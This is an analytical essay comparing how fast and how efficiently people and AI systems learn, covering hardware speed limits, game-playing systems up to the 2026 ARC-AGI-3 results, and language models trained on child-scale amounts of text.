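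The people stand for an AI and the aliens for its makers. Living half a billion years in three days requires a speed-up of about 60 billion, far more than the commonly quoted figure of a million. At that rate, the ten years between pictures last about 5 milliseconds for the aliens, so they are in effect showing the people a video at nearly 200 frames per second. With a speed-up of a million, the people would have about 8,000 years in those three days.

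Besides being fast, the people in the story are very clever and form a whole civilization, so they combine all three of Bostrom's forms. Yudkowsky's main moral is that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He argues that a perfect reasoner watching a webcam video of a falling apple would already be considering general relativity by the third frame. Fiction can't show that this is true, because the author decides what the characters infer.

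Much of the story is also spent waiting, with most people frozen while a crew of nine runs the Earth. They need only about 35 of the aliens' minutes to learn the aliens' psychology, get online and work out the network protocols. But someone still has to mix the vials, and thinking can't speed that up.

### From fast switches to fast thoughts

WGBH's *Your computer is bored by you* (2014) makes an extreme version of the popular comparison by counting each clock cycle as a computer's "thought". A 3-gigahertz processor would then have 30 billion thoughts in the ten seconds someone takes to open a web page. But a processor uses a cycle to carry out a basic instruction, such as adding two numbers, so by this measure even a simple calculator would think faster than any person.

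Each of the brain's steps involves much more work. Merkle points out that people can recognize an image in about a tenth of a second. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse, so recognition can pass through at most about 100 synapses in a row. Bostrom gives a limit of about a hundred sequential steps for anything the brain does in under a second. A sprinter can hear the starting gun and start running in less than 150 milliseconds, according to *It feels instantaneous, but how long does it really take to think* in The Conversation.

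The brain gets so much done in so few steps because billions of neurons work at the same time. Suppose it does 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 200 rounds of firing. Each round then lasts 5 milliseconds and contains 5 trillion operations. Now suppose a computer has to do the same operations with arithmetic units that each do 2 billion per second. The table assumes the units never wait for data.

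| Arithmetic units | Time for one round | Speed compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 minutes | 500,000 times slower |
| 500,000 | 5 milliseconds | the same |
| 5 million | 0.5 milliseconds | 10 times faster |
| 5 trillion | 0.5 nanoseconds | 10 million times faster |

The switches are ten million times faster than neurons in every row, but the computer gets the full benefit only if it has a separate unit for each of the 5 trillion operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has roughly half a million units by one engineer's count, so the last row would take about ten million chips. The chips would also have to exchange results every half nanosecond. Light travels only 15 centimeters in that time, and ten million chips can't fit into that space.

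Simulations of real neurons have run slowly for this reason. Popular Science's *Supercomputer Takes 40 Minutes To Create Super-Detailed Model Of 1 Second* describes one on Japan's K computer that ran 2,400 times slower than the brain activity it modeled. However, the researchers were testing the computer's limits, and a machine that only has to think may be able to leave out most of the biology.

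The hundred-step limit is also a reason to expect fast digital minds. If the brain needs only a hundred steps to recognize a face, a machine with enough parallel hardware might also need few steps, and could take each one much faster. It could also run algorithms that need millions of steps in a row, which Bostrom notes the brain can't run quickly.

### The time it takes to move data

A chip's arithmetic units often have to wait for data. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, shows how this affects a language model on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The chip has about 1.4 billion clock cycles per second, but fetching data from its nearest cache, a small store beside the arithmetic units, takes about 30 cycles. Fetching it from the next cache takes 200 to 350. Because of these and other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a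 neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

A typical model of the time had about 100 layers, with at least two matrix multiplications in each, and every layer needs the result of the one before. Erdil's estimate for one token is therefore

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

or 28 million clock cycles. That allows 50 tokens per second for a single answer. The chip can work on many answers at once, but this doesn't make any of them arrive sooner.

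Erdil compares a model producing 50 tokens per second with a person typing about one word per second and gets a gap of about 20-fold. For multiplying large numbers, the gap is more than ten-billion-fold. He concludes that it makes no sense to say current models think faster than people, and that total computation is a better measure. That goes too far, because 50 tokens per second is about nine times the average reading speed. But the comparison shows that the advantage depends heavily on the task and can be millions of times smaller than an estimate based on clock speed.

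Fifty tokens per second isn't a physical limit either. Gwern argues in *LLMs can be faster* (2025) that human-level systems could become much faster even if they never become much smarter than people. Companies such as Groq and Cerebras build chips that cut the delay between tokens. Developers can also make a model faster by removing layers, but this makes its answers worse.

In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could play as well as the best people, but only with far more time per move. This is a counterexample to one reader's objection to Erdil, that whenever AI succeeds at a task, it does it far faster than people. Selection may also explain part of the pattern, since people may not count a task as solved until a machine can do it in a practical amount of time. The first human-level AI could therefore be slow, even if later versions were fast.

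AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. It uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer follows links in a large network. It estimates 18 to 640 trillion TEPS for the brain, within a factor of ten of the best supercomputers at the time. This suggests that the brain compares much better with computers at moving information than the speed of its neurons implies, though TEPS doesn't measure the speed of a single thought.

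### A thousand steps per spike

Nate Soares and Yudkowsky defend a large speed advantage in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They allow for the possibility that a neural spike, a neuron's brief electrical signal, is much more complicated than the flip of a switch. Their online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, supposes that hundreds of transistors represent a neuron's state and have to change a thousand times in a row for each spike. Transistors can switch a billion times per second and even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times, so

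10<sup>9</sup> / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

A machine that needed a thousand cycles for each spike could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The earlier essay's estimate was a million times faster because it assumed a thousand cycles for a whole thought.

Soares and Yudkowsky don't predict how many transistors it would take to simulate a neuron in full. Their figure also leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, though they would be surprised if that took well over a thousand sequential steps. They want to show what is physically possible, which depends more on the number of sequential steps than on the total number of operations.

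A sceptic could still object that the calculation assumes enough circuits to handle all the neurons at once, whereas on existing AI chips many operations have to share the same circuits. A speed-up of 10,000 would leave one microsecond to simulate each interval between spikes, but the smallest matrix multiplication in Erdil's figures takes 4.5 microseconds. If each interval took one matrix multiplication, the speed-up would be at most about 2,200 by his figures, or about 100 with the chip working efficiently. Nobody has shown how to arrange transistors into a mind 10,000 times faster than a human's, although the transistors for one exist.

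In the comments on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a network its own circuit. He calculated that this could make a model run about a million times faster than the brain. Erdil replied that a single chip with 10<sup>15</sup> circuits would cover about two square kilometers, and light would take so long to cross it that the chip's clock could tick at most about 300,000 times per second. That would still be 300 times faster than the brain, for which the engineer had assumed 1,000 ticks per second.

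The engineer answered that designers would spread the circuits over thousands of chips connected by optical links, but that companies were unlikely to build such a machine because slower chips shared by many users earn more from the same silicon and power. So even if a very fast mind is physically possible, its owner would need a good reason to pay for the speed.

### Energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Erdil estimates that it does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly as many as an H100, which draws 700 watts. On that estimate, the brain is 35 times more energy-efficient. If Moravec's figure of 10<sup>14</sup> is right instead, the brain is only about 3.5 times more efficient, and if his earlier figure of 10<sup>13</sup> is right, the chip is more efficient.

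A data center can draw far more power from the grid than a body can supply to a brain from food. If a mind needed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at normal speed, running it a million times faster would take a million H100s and 700 megawatts for the chips alone, about the output of a large power station. A year of thought would use about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, whether it took a year on one chip or 31 seconds on a million. A person's brain uses about 175 kilowatt-hours in a year. In practice the fast version would use more energy than the slow one, because small matrix multiplications leave much of each chip idle and the chips would spend much of their time waiting for one another.

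## Learning by playing: game systems and new games, 2015 to 2026

Faster hardware shortens each attempt at a task, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. Games are a good way to compare how long people and software take per attempt and how many attempts they need, because a computer can log every move. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's London AI company, described a program that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s video game console.

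The program received only the pixels on the screen and the score. It learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its weights to favor those that led to more points. In 29 of the games it reached more than three quarters of a professional games tester's score. It had played each game for the equivalent of 38 days without a break, about 460 times as long as the tester, who had practiced each one for about two hours.

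### Learning by self-play

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, after training partly on records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

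Like the checkers program of the 1950s, AlphaGo Zero improved by playing and adjusting its weights, but it had a neural network where Samuel had chosen the factors by hand. Its training repeated these steps:

1. The network receives a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with a forecast of who will win.
2. A search program uses these outputs to explore 1,600 continuations, spending more of them on moves that look promising. The result is usually a better guide than the network's first guess.
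3. The program picks a move from the search results and does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
4. It stores every position with the search results and the name of the winner.
5. It adjusts the network's weights so that the first guess moves closer to the search results and the forecast closer to the actual outcome.
6. The improved network plays the next games, which makes the search better too.

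In the fifth step, the program tries to make this error as small as possible:

error = (z − v)<sup>2</sup> − Σ π log p

Here z is the outcome (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the forecast. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player won, the first part of the error is 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 0.64. The second part adds up over the legal moves, where π is the search's preference for a move and p is the network's. It is large when the network gave a low probability to a move that the search preferred. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.)

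A professional who plays five games a day for twenty years plays 5 × 365 × 20 = 36,500 games. AlphaGo Zero played 134 times as many. It learned about 2,400 times faster than the professional when measured by elapsed time, but 134 times slower when measured by games played. As in the invented example of Anna and her opponent, this is because it played many games at once. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games per second, but a game of 200 moves takes 80 seconds at 0.4 seconds per move, so about 1,500 games must have been running at once.

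The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. AlphaGo Zero ended up much stronger than any professional, and it took 36 hours, or roughly half the games, to overtake the version that had beaten Lee. The professional's count of 36,500 games leaves out everything learned from teachers and books, which condense the experience of many other players.

Later systems showed the same pattern in other games. AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. In chess it overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional program, after four hours of training on thousands of Google-designed AI chips. In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight in real time. The match was limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

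| System | Game | Elapsed time | Experience | Time one person would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3 days | 4.9 million games | 2,700 years at five games a day |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 9 hours | 44 million games | 24,000 years at five games a day |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million games | 13,000 years at five games a day |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 10 months | 45,000 years of play | 45,000 years without a break |

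### Why it takes so many games

The outcome of a game gives little information about any one move, so it can take thousands of games to learn from outcomes alone what a teacher can explain in a sentence. Suppose a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%. After n games, luck alone typically shifts the observed share of wins by 0.5/√n. For the improvement of 2 percentage points to be twice that size, n has to be (2 × 0.5/0.02)<sup>2</sup> = 2,500 games, and this is for one move in one position.

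AlphaGo Zero didn't have to learn every move this way, because its network applied what it learned to similar positions and its search gave the network a target for each move as well as for each game. But its first games were almost random, so they contained few examples of good play. Training also had to change the network's weights in small steps, because a large correction for one game can damage what the network learned from others.

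DeepMind had little reason to limit the number of games, because playing more took only computation. It chose to use 4.9 million, but Go can be learned from fewer. In 2019, David Wu's program KataGo overtook a leading open-source copy of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the computation.

Playing millions of games doesn't guarantee a complete grasp of Go. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which turned out to often misjudge groups of stones arranged in a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. KataGo had had little practice with such positions because they seldom came up in self-play. A person who understands why surrounded stones die can apply the idea to a ring without having seen one.

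### What people bring to a new game

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that people learn games quickly because they start with models of how the world works. People expect objects to persist and move along continuous paths, they look for causes, and they assume that creatures have goals.

Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes and avoiding animals. After 38 days of play, DeepMind's program scored less than a tenth as much as the tester. Improved versions eventually came close to the tester's score, but one had under 2% of it after five hours of play. Lake's team also pointed out that a person who knows Frostbite can immediately play for a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend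 by a narrow margin. A program trained to maximize the score would have to learn again.

The tester's two hours of practice were only a small part of the experience behind the score. The tester had also spent decades among real objects and, presumably, many hours on other video games, while DeepMind's program started each game with random weights. Because the 460-fold gap is between an experienced learner and one with no experience, it doesn't by itself show which has the better method of learning.

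Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much this prior knowledge matters in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a simple game with ladders, spikes, enemies and a key, and made versions with the same rules but different graphics. Some versions showed the ladders and enemies as plain colored blocks, while others filled the background with patterns so players couldn't tell which things were objects. People needed about two minutes for the original and more than twenty when the graphics hid most of the familiar clues.

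Knowing what a key or a ladder is for helped people less than more general expectations did, such as that objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike. A learning program had no knowledge of keys and ladders, so it did about as well without those clues as with them, but it was much slower than people on the original game.

Software can close much of the gap in other ways. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which trained for two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. Its median score was 109%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%. DeepMind's 2015 program did about as well but used roughly 500 times as much play.

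EfficientZero learns to predict what will happen after each action, and it uses this model of the game to try out moves before making them. It also trains on its recorded play many times. This extra computation takes the place of more play, so training on two hours of play took about seven hours on four graphics cards. Unusually for a game-playing program, it needed no more play than a person, though it took longer overall.

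The median doesn't show how much EfficientZero's results varied between games. It far surpassed people at some games, but in Frostbite it scored less than a tenth of the human score. The 26 games also don't include Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must explore for a long time before scoring any points.

### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

A program can also get good at a game because its developers trained it on that game or designed it with the game in mind. To rule this out, a test needs games the learner has never seen. François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he later co-founded the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation to measure it. The foundation released its third benchmark, or standard test, in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark's 135 small video games, of which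 25 are public and the rest private.

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can use at most five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by trying things. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine the ideas from earlier ones.

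The designers allowed only the general knowledge that Dubey's players relied on most: objects, basic geometry and physics, and the idea that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go". Nothing moves until the player does, so quick reflexes don't help. The foundation also tested levels with a program that pressed buttons at random. It aimed to reject any level the program could solve more than once in 10,000 tries, but made some exceptions for tutorial levels.

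ARC-AGI-3 measures sample efficiency by counting actions, which are moves that affect the game. It doesn't count reasoning between moves or measure elapsed time, so a model could think for an hour before a move without changing its score.

### The human baseline

The foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to play at a test center in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

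ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by people, although most people can't solve all of them. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. Across all 25 games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

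The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If four or five of ten players complete a level, the baseline is the third-best player's count. The "median person" is therefore better at the game than a typical participant, who may have given up or run out of time.

A level that takes a person h actions and a program a actions earns a score of

(h/a)<sup>2</sup>

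up to a limit. If the baseline is 10 actions, a program that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 50 gets 4%. At five times the baseline, the foundation stops the run to save money. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games.

The baseline was stricter at the launch in March. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it came from the second-best of the ten players, and beating that player earned nothing extra. In April the foundation switched to the median player and let a level earn up to 115%. It had found that a lucky early choice could produce an unusually low count and set an unfair standard, and that a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

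The new rule can greatly raise a good player's score. If the second-best person needs 10 actions on a level and the median person needs 15, a program that also needs 15 scores 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The change hardly affects a program that finishes almost nothing. The four frontier models (the most capable models of the time) that the foundation tested at the launch scored between 0.00% and 0.37% under the old rule and between 0.10% and 0.50% under the new one.

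### From under 1% to 99.9%

Failure to see what was on the screen doesn't fully explain these first scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game when it used a strategy program that researchers had written by hand. The same program didn't carry over to a new game, where the model stayed at 0%.

By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI investigated why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept a record of moves and short notes, but deleted the oldest part once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model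 had to work out the game again at each turn from what was left.

OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest material with a summary, a method it calls compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

Chollet accepted such settings, The Decoder reports, provided that they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer could use them. He acknowledged that different settings make models from different companies harder to compare. The foundation now publishes results for two set-ups:

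- In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write in its replies. It works the same way for every company's models.
- In the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the company's own software summarizes long conversations.

A person playing under the first set-up would forget all their thoughts after every move and have to rely on a notebook. The second set-up is closer to how the human testers played, since they could remember their earlier thoughts.

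GPT-6 Astra came out in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on 55 private games at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

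The amount of reasoning hardly affected scores with the adapter, but without it the best reasoning setting scored more than three times as high as the worst. Retaining earlier thoughts also saved time, and Astra used about half as many tokens with the adapter on the games it solved both ways.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that software might learn to finish the games but would still need far more exploration than people, which Astra disproved. Its margin over the median player was large enough that it would probably have done well under the original scoring too.

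Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It wrote down where the objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next, in a compact shorthand that resembled algebra. Impossible Research, an AI company, had tried a related method earlier in the year. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a working program, test it against what happened, and use it to plan moves. This is close to what Lake's team had recommended. The 99% score covers only public games, and it isn't a pure first-attempt result, because Zeng and Wang's team reran games that went badly with a stronger model and kept the better score.

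Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that Astra's top score depended on a proprietary software adapter that competitors couldn't use. This objection is stronger for comparisons between companies than for comparisons with people, because the adapter contains no hints about the games. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since scored 97.5% with its own adapter.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results as of December. GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Under the Standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, while Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8%. The research group Tufa Labs won a separate competition, for systems that anyone can download and run offline, with 72.56%. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

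### Experience from before the first game

Astra's result reverses the 2015 finding, since a program now needs less experience of a new game than a person does. However, DeepMind's Atari player started each game with random weights, whereas Astra had already learned from a vast amount of text and further training. The people in San Francisco also had decades of experience with objects. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the last few minutes of each learner's experience, so it can't show which needed less experience in total to reach that level of skill.

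It is also hard to say how new the games were to the models. The foundation suspects that earlier models had been trained, accidentally or on purpose, on material like its older puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on one of those puzzles, the model used the benchmark's usual code for colors, such as 3 for green, although nobody had mentioned the code or the name of the test.

Something similar may have helped Claude Opus 5, which raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 to 30.2% in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. When a puzzle combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.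 Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though the test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

Astra also came out after the format was public, so it could have had the same advantage. Its score would still be meaningful, because the 55 private games differ from the public ones and a model can't have memorized them. People who have played many video games also have an advantage. But the score may overstate how quickly Astra would learn something that doesn't resemble a puzzle game.

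### Simple worlds and energy use

In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, the game waits for the player, and each level has a definite end. A learner who finds a rule can rely on it from then on. A new employee who learns how to calm one angry customer may find that the same approach fails with the next, and can't undo the attempt. ARC Prize itself says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that a perfect score isn't proof of human-level AI.

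People still have the advantage in some other games. The company Skillprint had teams play a platform game in which a virtual rope connected the players, so they had to coordinate their jumps. According to *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026), human teams won 84% of their games, while teams of AI models that included GPT-6 Astra won 14%. Skillprint sells this kind of evaluation, and there were only 25 human games, though luck can't easily explain such a large difference. The result concerns teamwork and control in a moving game and doesn't measure how many attempts a player needs to learn the rules.

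Astra's efficiency in actions also required expensive computation. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed, and most of that paid for their time. ARC Prize estimates that a brain running on 20 watts uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session of about nine games. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

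Astra's price has to cover chips, buildings, staff and profit as well as electricity, so it doesn't measure energy use. But if only 1% of the price went on electricity at the same rate, each game would use about 17 kilowatt-hours, roughly 5,000 times as much as the brain.

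## Learning by reading: language models and children, 2018 to 2026

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than a person to learn a new game, but it had already read a vast amount of text. The amount that language models read has grown quickly. In 2018 Google's BERT, one of the first models to do many language tasks well after general training on text, learned from about 3.3 billion words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, and that a child has heard about 100 million words by the age of thirteen. In 2025 Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens.

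Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, at three quarters of a word per token. That is about 110,000 times as many words as a child encounters if we count 100 million words per childhood. An adult reading nonstop at the average speed of 238 words per minute would read 125 million words a year and take about 90,000 years to finish.

| Model | Words of training text | Childhoods | Years of non-stop reading |
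|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2018 | 3.3 billion | 33 | 26 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 225 billion | 2,250 | 1,800 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 11 trillion | 110,000 | 90,000 |
| Qwen3, 2025 | 27 trillion | 270,000 | 220,000 |

The figure for children is rough. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 100 million to 1 billion words by age thirteen. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimates that adults say about 1,500 words an hour to a young child, which at twelve waking hours a day comes to 561,000 words a month and 88 million in thirteen years. Llama 3 was trained on more than 10,000 times as many words as even the billion-word estimate for a child.

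### Why later words take less practice

Frank studied how learning changes as experience accumulates. His data on children came from checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. The checklists covered 1,841 children between eight months and three years old, in three American English collections, one Norwegian and one Japanese. He included only children with at least three checklists, so he could follow each child over time.

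His model treats every word as a bucket. Each time the child hears the word, a drop falls into its bucket, and when the bucket is full the child knows the word. Some buckets are larger than others because some words are harder. Earlier versions of this model mostly assumed that all drops are the same size, but Frank let them grow as the child gets older. The odds that a child says a certain word (the chance of saying it divided by the chance of not saying it) are then

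odds = C × t<sup>κ</sup>

where t is the child's age and C depends on the child and the word. If the exponent κ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to the amount of speech heard so far. If κ is above 1, later speech counts for more than earlier speech.

The five collections gave exponents between 10.6 and 13.3. Suppose a toddler has a 10% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months and has heard a third more speech by 24 months. The chance would rise to 13% with an exponent of 1, but to 75% with an exponent of 11.5. The model without acceleration fits the data very badly. It has children learning the checklist words at ages from five months to twenty-one years, although the checklists cover only the first three years.

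The acceleration explains why children need so little practice with the words they learn late. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank used transcripts to estimate how many times children had heard each word by the age at which half of them say it. The estimates fell steeply with that age for nouns, verbs and other kinds of words. Late words are also rarer, so some decline would occur even if children learned the same amount from each hearing at every age. But for nouns, the decline was about seven times as steep as the model without acceleration predicts.

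Frank then trained copies of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI designed in 2019, on up to 24 million words of recorded conversation with children. This is roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He made 18 training sets of different sizes, trained ten models on each, and measured how well they predicted 609 words from the checklists. The exponents clustered around 1. The models' average error followed a formula that also describes much larger models:

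error = E + B/D<sup>0.32</sup>

D is the number of words in the training text, B is a constant, and E is the error that more text cannot remove, because language is never fully predictable. Each doubling of the text removes about 20% of the avoidable error, whether the model starts from half a million words or ten million. Halving the avoidable error takes almost nine times as much text. Children, by contrast, learned a growing share of what they had left to learn.

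Whether a child says a word and how well a model predicts it are different measures. Frank partly addressed this by fitting the curve he had used for the models to the children's data, which still gave exponents of about 10 and 8 in two of the English collections. But a child may understand "spoon" for months before being able to pronounce it. Frank acknowledges that the checklists also reflect changes in children's general speaking ability, so the exponents may exaggerate how much learning speeds up. The data also stop at age three, and the evidence comes from how well the models fit, not from an experiment on children.

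He suggests two causes of the acceleration. Children's memory improves and they recognize words faster, so they get more out of each sentence. They also learn how to learn. A child who already knows "dog" and "chase" can work out from "the dog is chasing the ibex" that an ibex is probably an animal. Changes in what parents say are a less likely cause, because the amount of speech per hour hardly changes with the child's age and parents don't usually adjust their language closely to the child's level.

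### Models on a child's ration of words

Since 2023 researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a new track for models that learn from English, Dutch and Chinese. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the standard tracks don't limit computation, so the contest rewards sample efficiency almost regardless of how much computation training takes.

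The best-known test in the contest, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the leading systems. GPT-BERT, which is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks, scored highest, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and the majority answer of a group scores 96%.

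Ten times as much text therefore added only five points. Bazin and colleagues conclude that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words, and that more text mostly improves what a model can already do. Some constructions remain hard for models. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. Models did barely better than chance on tests of this kind of question, and going from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. Children process grammar much as adults do by about age five, when they have heard some 50 million words.

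These results matter for an old dispute in linguistics. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear is compatible with endless grammars, so children must be born with constraints that lead them to the right one. Some researchers think language models have refuted this, because nobody builds a grammar into them. Bazin's team disagree, since models trained on only as many words as a child hears haven't yet matched people. But this doesn't show that Chomsky was right, either.

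The word limit is also less strict than it sounds. Until 2025 a model could go through its text any number of times, and it can now make ten passes. A model that reads 100 million words ten times processes a billion, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The organizers argued that people can keep learning from memories of what they heard, but Bazin's team object that the organizers didn't justify this claim. Researchers have observed replay in sleeping rats, which makes the idea plausible but doesn't show how much speech a child replays.

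Language models learn grammar faster than they learn about the world. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a system that learns how to split words into pieces while it learns to predict them. After training on 100 million words, it scored 78% on BLiMP, a grammar test, against 75% for a standard GPT-2. On a test of judging which situations are plausible, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 55% and GPT-2 scored 54%.

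*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) trained models on the speech of individual families. Twenty English-speaking families had recorded their daily lives from the child's point of view, when the children were between six months and three years old. GPT-2 scored 55% on a simple grammar test when trained on one average family, 58% when trained on the family that had recorded the most, and 67% when trained on all twenty. On world knowledge it stayed at 50% even with all the recordings.

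Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families sometimes differed by several points. Besides the amount of speech, the variety of sentence structures and the strength of the links between neighboring words seemed to matter. Feng and colleagues also tested whether children learn words later if the models have trouble predicting them. The models' predictions were no better a guide to when children learn a word than how often the word occurs.

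These models were trained on very little data. By Frank's estimate, the largest family's transcripts contain little more speech than a child hears in a month, and all twenty together contain about five months' worth.

### Is the comparison fair?

Word counts leave out much of a child's experience. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) treats comparisons between children and models as accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because websites are unlike the speech children hear and children also learn by seeing, touching and talking with people. LeCun's estimate of the data that enters through the eyes is one attempt to measure what word counts omit.

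The effect of conversation is easier to test in a model. Mayer Martins and colleagues had a small model write the continuation of a fairy tale about 331,000 times. A larger model acted as teacher, scoring each story for readability, coherence and creativity, and training adjusted the small model's weights to raise those scores. After reading 90 million words and then practicing this way, the small model wrote better stories than a model that had read 500 million words and had no teacher. The feedback stage used about 1 million words of input, so by this measure it did as much as 410 million words of ordinary reading.

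The comparison overstates the benefit of feedback, though. The input doesn't include the stories the small model wrote itself, which were up to 100 tokens each and about 33 million tokens in total. The teacher also judged the final stories, so a student that had learned what this particular teacher rates highly would look like a better storyteller. And the teacher was a version of Llama 3, which had itself been trained on 15 trillion tokens. Most grammar scores hardly changed, but the student did get slightly better at keeping track of people and objects in a text, which the teacher hadn't tested directly. Feedback from an expert isn't unfair in itself, since a child's parents have also learned from other people, but it means that counting the learner's words leaves out much of what goes into the learning.

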